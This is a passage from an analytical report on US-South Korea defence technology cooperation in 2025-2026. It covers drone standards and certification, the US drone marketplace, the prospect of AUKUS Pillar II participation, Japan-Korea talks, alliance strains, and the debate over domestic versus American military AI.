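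- exchanges of information on how each country tests and evaluates advanced weapons

The second point concerned a memorandum on drones the two countries had signed in May. The third could matter a good deal for AI. A certificate confirms that a drone meets a standard, but buyers in the other country also need to know how it was tested. A drone that finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear weather may find far fewer in fog, so its certificate is of little use to a US buyer who does not know which conditions the South Korean testers used. If the two militaries trust each other's test records, they can also avoid repeating expensive trials.

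The meeting was probably not a formal session of the DSTEC, although Lee and Michael held the ranks that the ministers had specified for it. Yang does not mention the committee in describing the talks, and Lee's trip had a much wider purpose. Lee also met two members of Congress, Ryan Zinke and Pat Harrigan, and sought US support on shipbuilding, submarine fuel and the transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON). In a headline for the South Korean news agency Newspim, 오 (2026) also presents AI and drones as part of a package with ships and submarines.

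The new council could be the working level that the DSTEC lacked. Directors can meet often and prepare technical proposals for a vice minister and an under secretary to approve. Alternatively, the two sides may have found the DSTEC too hard to convene and created the council to replace it. In that case the new body would have less authority, because directors usually cannot move large sums between programmes or overrule a military service that does not want to share its data.

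It is unclear whether the DSTEC has met since June 2026, and no project can yet be traced to it. The KIDD in Busan that September dealt mainly with OPCON and with ship and aircraft maintenance, according to *한미, 전작권 전환 가속 협력…부산서 조선·MRO 동맹도 강화* (정, 2026). The ministers would normally have reported on the committee at the autumn SCM, but that meeting was postponed to early 2027.

In 2024, the leaders of the three AUKUS members offered to consult South Korea about Pillar II, which is the furthest step they have clearly announced. It remains uncertain whether South Korea has since joined a project or trial. Its forces take part in Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia, and AUKUS navies ran underwater trials during the 2025 edition. However, many countries attend the exercise, and taking part does not bring a country into Pillar II.

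### Would joining be worth it?

Supporters of South Korean participation first cite technology. In August 2023 the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee urged the UK government to propose inviting Japan and South Korea into the technology side of AUKUS. Shin argued for participation in Melbourne by stressing what South Korea could offer. The attraction for Seoul would be access to work on undersea sensors, autonomy and electronic warfare before the designs are fixed.

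South Korea's manufacturing capacity is a further argument for including it in Pillar II. In December 2023, Hanwha's Australian arm signed a contract to supply the Australian Army with 129 Redback infantry fighting vehicles, all built in Australia. In Melbourne, the ministers of both countries praised the idea of jointly producing equipment and selling it in new markets. The Redback contract shows that a South Korean company can win the trust of an AUKUS member and build in its territory, although Hanwha did so without Pillar II.

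Austin and Kim tied technology cooperation to strengthening the alliance's combined capabilities. South Korea can work on common standards with the United States directly, as Lee and Michael agreed to do, so Pillar II would mainly help it work with Australia and the United Kingdom. For example, all four countries could use the same software on their P-8As.

China's reaction is the most obvious political risk of joining. When the AUKUS ministers named Japan as a possible partner in April 2024, China's foreign ministry expressed serious concern and accused the three countries of forming exclusive blocs. South Koreans also remember 2017, when China restricted group tours and put pressure on the retailer Lotte after Seoul agreed to host a US missile defence battery. China did not retaliate on that scale after the Melbourne meeting or the leaders' statement, but this is only mildly reassuring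 because Seoul had discussed joining without announcing a project that Beijing could punish.

Secrecy rules are a more practical obstacle. The AUKUS ministers made the protection of sensitive data a condition for any partner, and the export exemption covers only the three members. An exemption for South Korea, even one limited to a single project, would probably do more for joint AI work than another statement of interest. Neither the SCM ministers nor Lee and Michael announced such an exemption.

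It is also unclear what South Korea would be joining. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in December 2026, Bryce Barros warns that Pillar II risks "generating activity without consistently delivering operational capability". Successful trials do not guarantee that troops will receive the equipment. Barros wants the members to start from a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment or better interoperability would solve it, and experiment only on what remains. Barros also wants them to measure how long it takes to get from an agreed need to the first equipment in service.

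That advice would suit South Korea too. A request to join "AI and autonomy" gives the three members little to decide on. A proposal to track small submarines in shallow, noisy water, a problem South Korea has faced for decades, would show them what data it can bring and what it wants in return. The three members already work on undersea sensing.

Seoul's own priorities may have done as much as any of these obstacles to sideline Pillar II. Yang calls OPCON the most urgent issue of Lee's June visit, followed by shipbuilding and fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. By September the United States was also pressing South Korea to send military forces to the Strait of Hormuz, 정 reports. The submarine plan shows how much Seoul now relies on direct deals with Washington. Trump has approved a nuclear-powered submarine with a hull built in South Korea and fuel from the United States. If Congress also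 agrees, South Korea will get nuclear-powered submarine capability, as Australia does through Pillar I, without having joined AUKUS.

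## Drones, Japan and delayed alliance talks, 2025 to 2026

On 2 October 2025 Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, met Ahn Gyu-back, then South Korea's defence minister, in Seoul. They agreed to expand joint research, production and operation of drones, according to The Financial News' *ROK-U.S. Alliance Accelerates Common Drone Standards, Evolving into a 'Drone Alliance'?* (2026). During the visit Driscoll called drones the biggest security threat on the Korean peninsula and said the US Army needed to work with South Korea's manufacturers and technology companies as well as its military.

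Seoul had its own reasons to agree. In December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one briefly entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office. South Korea sent up fighter jets and attack helicopters but failed to bring down any of the drones. Army Recognition's *U.S. and South Korea Launch Joint Counter-Drone Alliance* concludes that air defences built to stop aircraft and missiles do not automatically stop small drones.

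### The memorandum of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Jeon Jun-beom, head of the MND's Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau, signed a memorandum of intent on drones and counter-drone systems with Patrick Mason, who handles exports and foreign cooperation for the US Army.

They agreed to work quickly on common standards for parts of small military drones, such as batteries and communication modules. If South Korean batteries do not fit American drones, each army has to bring its own spares. With shared dimensions and performance tests, a US platoon could use South Korean batteries in its drones. The communication module matters just as much because it determines how far a drone can fly from its operator when an enemy is jamming.

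They also want a common certification system for both countries' drones. An official from DTaQ, the South Korean agency that checks the quality of military equipment, expects to play a central part in this.

Under the commercial part of the memorandum, South Korean drones and counter-drone systems are to get priority for registration on an online marketplace run by the US defence department. The MND hopes that both forces will then buy and operate the same products.

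A working-level group was supposed to settle the details, and The Financial News expected the two sides to form it immediately. Five weeks later, vice minister Lee Doo-hee and US under secretary Emil Michael agreed to create a body for drone standards and certification, which may be the same group. It is unclear whether that body has met.

The MND's AI bureau signed the memorandum, but little of it concerns AI. Its known terms do not cover training data or software, and two drones with the same battery and radio can still run software that cannot exchange target data. The harder subject of data sharing came up in April, when officers and industry experts discussed it alongside unmanned systems at KORDEF, a defence symposium at Camp Humphreys, the main US base in South Korea (U.S. Forces Korea, *KORDEF 2026 held at Camp Humphreys in Pyeongtaek*, 2026).

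### What the memorandum commits them to

A memorandum of intent records what two parties plan to do but normally doesn't legally oblige them to do it. The MND cannot use this one to make the US Army buy a South Korean drone or accept a South Korean certificate, and Seoul has not promised to buy American equipment. Purchases would need contracts, and recognising each other's certificates would need a further agreement. The memorandum gives officials on both sides a list of tasks and a reason to work on them.

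According to Army Recognition, the two governments have not announced quantities, a delivery schedule or a drone type. Bernama's *S. Korea, US Agree To Establish Joint Supply Chain* (2026) calls the document a "preliminary agreement", which is more accurate than calling it a drone alliance, as some headlines do.

The two governments also describe the agreement differently. The MND stresses that South Korean firms will be able to sell. Four days after the signing, the US military's media service, DVIDS, reported in *JIATF-401 Drone Defense Marketplace Broadens Allied Access to Counter-Drone Capabilities* (2026) that South Korea, Australia and Poland had signed agreements that let them buy counter-drone equipment. The article quotes Brigadier General Matt Ross, whose task force runs the counter-drone marketplace, as saying that allies "want to purchase American-made counter-drone technologies".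 It names Driscoll as the US signatory, so it may be describing a companion document.

Ross came closer to Seoul's version in June, when he promised a "2-way" marketplace in a statement from the U.S. Army (2026), but he also talked about preparing American industry to produce more.

### Is South Korea buying or selling?

On 24 March 2026, the US Army opened an online marketplace where its own units, other agencies and allied governments can buy drones it has vetted (U.S. Army's *US Army launches online marketplace to revolutionize drone acquisition*). By August, the US defence department had combined it with the counter-drone store on a single website (Winkler 2026, *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality*). This is probably the platform that the MND expected by the end of the year.

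Sales had passed $750 million by mid-August and reached $800 million by mid-October. In *US Army expands drone marketplace to 33 nations*, Bernstein (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Japan and Canada, signed statements of intent on 13 October, bringing the total to 33. South Korea is very probably one of the 33, since the US Army listed it in June among the countries with agreements. Neither Winkler nor Bernstein breaks the sales down by country, and US Army units may have made most of the purchases.

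Taking part mainly allows a foreign government to buy products that US officials have already cleared for export, using a faster form of Foreign Military Sales, the US programme for government-to-government arms deals.

Selling drones to the US military is harder because US law restricts purchases of those with certain Chinese parts. US Army assessors therefore take a drone apart to see where its components come from, and inspect it for cybersecurity weaknesses. If it passes, Army units can buy it directly. The assessors' report can also help the maker qualify for Blue UAS, the US defence department's list of approved drones.

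Herald Business' *Agreement timed to Korea-US defense and defense industry cooperation conference in Washington* describes two American certification routes for South Korean drone makers, Blue UAS and Green UAS. Green UAS is a civilian scheme run by an American industry association. Since July 2025, a company with Green UAS certification has been able to apply for Blue UAS through a faster process. In June 2026 South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, signed a memorandum with the association and said it would try to have South Korean bodies recognised as evaluators. So a month after Jeon and Mason signed, South Korean laboratories still could not carry out evaluations for American certification.

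To enter the marketplace, counter-drone products must also meet data-exchange standards that the United States and the United Kingdom agreed in March 2026, before South Korea signed anything. South Korea could plausibly offer Cheongwang, a laser weapon that Hanwha Aerospace developed with the Agency for Defense Development. It can disable a small drone two or three kilometres away for about 2,000 won ($1.40) a shot, but it has to hold the beam on the drone for 10 to 20 seconds and works less well in bad weather.

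As of early December 2026, no South Korean drone was known to have been listed or sold on the marketplace. A South Korean firm could have supplied a component through an American partner without announcing it, but that would be much less than the MND described in May.

There has been more progress on batteries. On 19 November the MND said it would draft South Korean rules for the size and testing of small drone batteries, based on existing US standards. It aims to enact them in the first half of 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea to set standards for small drone batteries to boost compatibility* (2026). In practice, the "common standard" is an American one that South Korea adopts, which is reasonable because many US allies already use it and South Korean battery makers could sell to them.

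On 1 November the MND replaced its Drone Operations Command, which had about 280 staff, with a Defense Drone Agency of 100. The army, air force and marines now operate the drones, while the agency tests technology and standardises equipment. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* that the ministry wants a certification scheme modelled on Blue UAS, so that the forces can buy approved commercial drones faster.

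If South Korean testers look for the same faults as American ones, Washington will find it easier to trust their results, though it will not be obliged to. The timing matters because the South Korean military plans to acquire more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, and the batteries and radios it chooses now could stay in service for years. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, a think tank, doubts that the forces are ready. Shin told Bahk that procurement takes far too long and that "we keep trying to equip drones with expensive systems".

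The US and South Korean militaries have so far trained near each other's drones more than they have shared them. On 5 August, US Marines fired an explosive-carrying attack drone in South Korea for the first time, during joint training at Pocheon, near the border. Marines operated the drone, a Neros Archer made by an American company (Bahk, 2026, *US Marines hold first FPV attack drone live-fire drill in Korea*).

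### The agreement with Japan

Now that Japan has joined the marketplace, it and South Korea could soon be buying compatible drones from American suppliers, but they are much further from developing any together. On 28 June 2026, Ahn and his Japanese counterpart, Shinjiro Koizumi, met in Seoul and agreed on "continuing discussions on cooperating in cutting-edge technology sectors, including AI", according to their joint statement, quoted in *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026). The headline overstates this, since the ministers promised only more talks and named no project, budget or committee.

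The sentence containing the AI clause also covered search and rescue exercises and exchanges between the two countries' aerobatic teams. Even these modest activities had been difficult. In November 2025 Japan refused to refuel the South Korean team because it had trained near Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. Japan did refuel the team in January 2026, and on 7 June the two navies held their first joint search and rescue exercise in nine years. Koizumi was the first Japanese defence minister in 11 years to visit Seoul for bilateral talks.

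Japan also wants an Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement, under which the two countries' forces could supply each other with food, fuel, ammunition and transport in an emergency. The governments came close to one in 2012 but gave up after a public backlash in South Korea, where many people feared it would lead to Japanese forces entering the country. President Lee Jae Myung said on 8 June 2026 that there was a practical need for the agreement but that South Koreans would find it emotionally hard to accept. The ministers left the agreement out of their statement.

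Joint AI research would be less visible than Japanese supply ships in a South Korean port, so it might be easier to defend. But useful research would require each side to share military data, and a government that hesitates to exchange fuel will probably be careful with sonar recordings or radar tracks. Senior defence officials met again on 8 September and stressed the importance of working with the United States, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced an AI project since the June meeting.

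### Strains with Washington

Relations with the United States were also uneasy in 2026. On 12 May The Financial News reported, in *South Korean and U.S. defense chiefs meet at the Pentagon* (2026), that Washington had restricted the intelligence it gives Seoul about North Korea after the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, disclosed the location of North Korean nuclear facilities. The evidence for the restriction is thin, because the newspaper cites no official and does not explain what Washington withheld. It remains uncertain whether normal sharing has resumed.

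The effect on AI would depend on which kind of intelligence was limited. Engineers need pictures of real North Korean missile launchers to train software to recognise them, and South Korea has fewer sources of such pictures without American satellites, so a limit on imagery would slow their work. A limit on written assessments of nuclear sites would hardly affect it.

Senior officials held two rounds of the Korea-US Integrated Defense Dialogue (KIDD) in 2026. The first took place in Washington on 12 and 13 May. The joint statement published by the U.S. Department of War mentions neither AI nor drones, although Jeon and Mason signed their memorandum two days later. At the second, in Busan in September, the delegations reviewed progress on the 2025 communique, which includes the ministers' pledge on AI. But their main promise was to speed up the transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON),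 according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US vow to strengthen cooperation to accelerate wartime OPCON transition* (2026). Cooperation on drones advanced mostly because a bureau director and an Army export official handled it separately from these talks.

Between the two rounds, on 16 August, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to scale back "inappropriate and hostile" drills with South Korea, one day before the 11-day Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise began. He also praised contacts with Kim Jong Un and complained that Seoul had not helped the United States fight Iran. Seoul replied that it was discussing possible military contributions in the Strait of Hormuz, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Asian allies stress 'critical cooperation' with US*.

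South Korean officials said the exercise had started as planned, and the allies still used it to assess the future combined headquarters. It is unclear how much of the exercise they cut. Repeated cuts would give the two militaries fewer chances to find faults in their command links before a war.

The 58th Security Consultative Meeting (SCM), which both governments had expected in October, slipped to November, then December, then early 2027. *한미 국방장관, SCM 내년초 개최키로...28년만에 해 넘겨* (정, 2026) reports that it is the first SCM to move into the following year since 1998. The US defence department blamed scheduling conflicts. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US agree to hold key defense talks after midterm elections* (2026) also mentions the two governments' dispute over when to transfer OPCON.

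Pete Hegseth and South Korea's new defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, confirmed the delay on 28 October in Cebu, in the Philippines. They talked for about 40 minutes instead of the planned 15 (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*). 정 noted that they promised a "timely" transfer of OPCON, whereas the officials in Busan had promised to accelerate it. Kang said Hegseth dismissed talk of strains in the alliance as "fake news" (Bahk, 2026, *Defense minister says Hegseth dismissed talk of alliance strains as 'fake news'*).

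Scheduling may well explain part of the delay, but the change of wording points to a real difference. The immediate effect on technology cooperation is that ministers issued no communique in 2026 in which they could turn the AI pledge into a project or explain what had become of their joint technology committee, the DSTEC. South Korea can enact the battery rules alone, without waiting for the ministers.

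Hegseth and Kang Shin-chul also agreed to meet in Washington in December, but there was no sign by 5 December that they had. On 4 December, the MND announced separate talks in Washington for 7 and 8 December, at which a deputy minister and a US deputy assistant secretary would discuss nuclear deterrence (The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence*).

### Whose AI should South Korea use?

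These strains bear on a dispute within South Korea about how far its forces should rely on American AI. Eun-ho Kang, the former procurement chief, wants the United States to supply the AI and system design while South Korea builds the machines. Kang argues that "physical AI", the kind that steers drones, vehicles and robots, needs so much data, software, computing hardware and engineering that one country can hardly manage it. Kang believes the allies could together outdo China's manufacturing base.

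History gives some support to the view that dependence is manageable and can lead to independence later. When South Korea bought F-16 fighters, it obtained Lockheed Martin's help in developing the T-50 trainer jet, and the skills South Korean engineers gained became the basis for the country's own KF-21 fighter. Kang also notes that Washington has almost never refused an export licence for the American parts in weapons that South Korea sells abroad.

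Kang knows the subject well but is not neutral, having spent more than 31 years promoting the defence industry and cooperation with the United States. South Korean manufacturers would also gain from the plan, and some already have American partners. The Korea Times reported that Hyundai Rotem signed a memorandum with the US firm Shield AI in October 2025. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, has signed memoranda with LIG Nex1, Korean Air and DAPA, according to Kim's *Anduril Signs MOUs With South Korean Government, Companies*.

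Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, wants the military to use domestic AI instead. At a seminar in June 2026 it proposed combining its HyperCLOVA X language model with its own data centres, including small ones on ships, at frontline bases and in mobile command posts. Commanders could then keep using the AI if an enemy cut their connection to the central network. Companies also see an advantage in a market where customers care about security and control of their data, according to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026). Another firm, NC AI, is building a model that lets robots simulate their surroundings, as part of a project for the Agency for Defense Development.

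These companies would profit from a rule that favours domestic suppliers. Naver set up its defence team only that month, and one of its own executives made the claim that its AI can turn battlefield data into a single picture. NC AI says its model comes close to Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 core tasks while needing far fewer graphics processors, but those results do not prove that it would work in combat. Domestic software may still run on foreign chips. In a combined operation it would also have to exchange targets with US systems, so Kang wants engineers from both countries to design the connections together.

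In the same article, Kang warns that the alliance no longer guarantees automatic American intervention and that South Korea needs a minimum ability to deter North Korea independently. Kang's plan is weak here because such deterrence would be hard to achieve with AI that only an American supplier could update. If the reported limits on intelligence are accurate, then after a political quarrel Washington is willing to withhold something Seoul relies on.

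The South Korean government has so far supported both approaches. DAPA has a memorandum with Anduril, while the Agency for Defense Development chose NC AI and Hyundai Rotem for its robot project. Hyundai Rotem now works with both a domestic and an American AI firm. Contract terms may matter more than the supplier's nationality. South Korea could use American software with much less risk if it could run the software on its own servers, retrain it on its own data and keep it working without the supplier's permission. If an American company refuses those terms, the case for a domestic system is strong, especially for tasks that South Korean forces might have to carry out alone.
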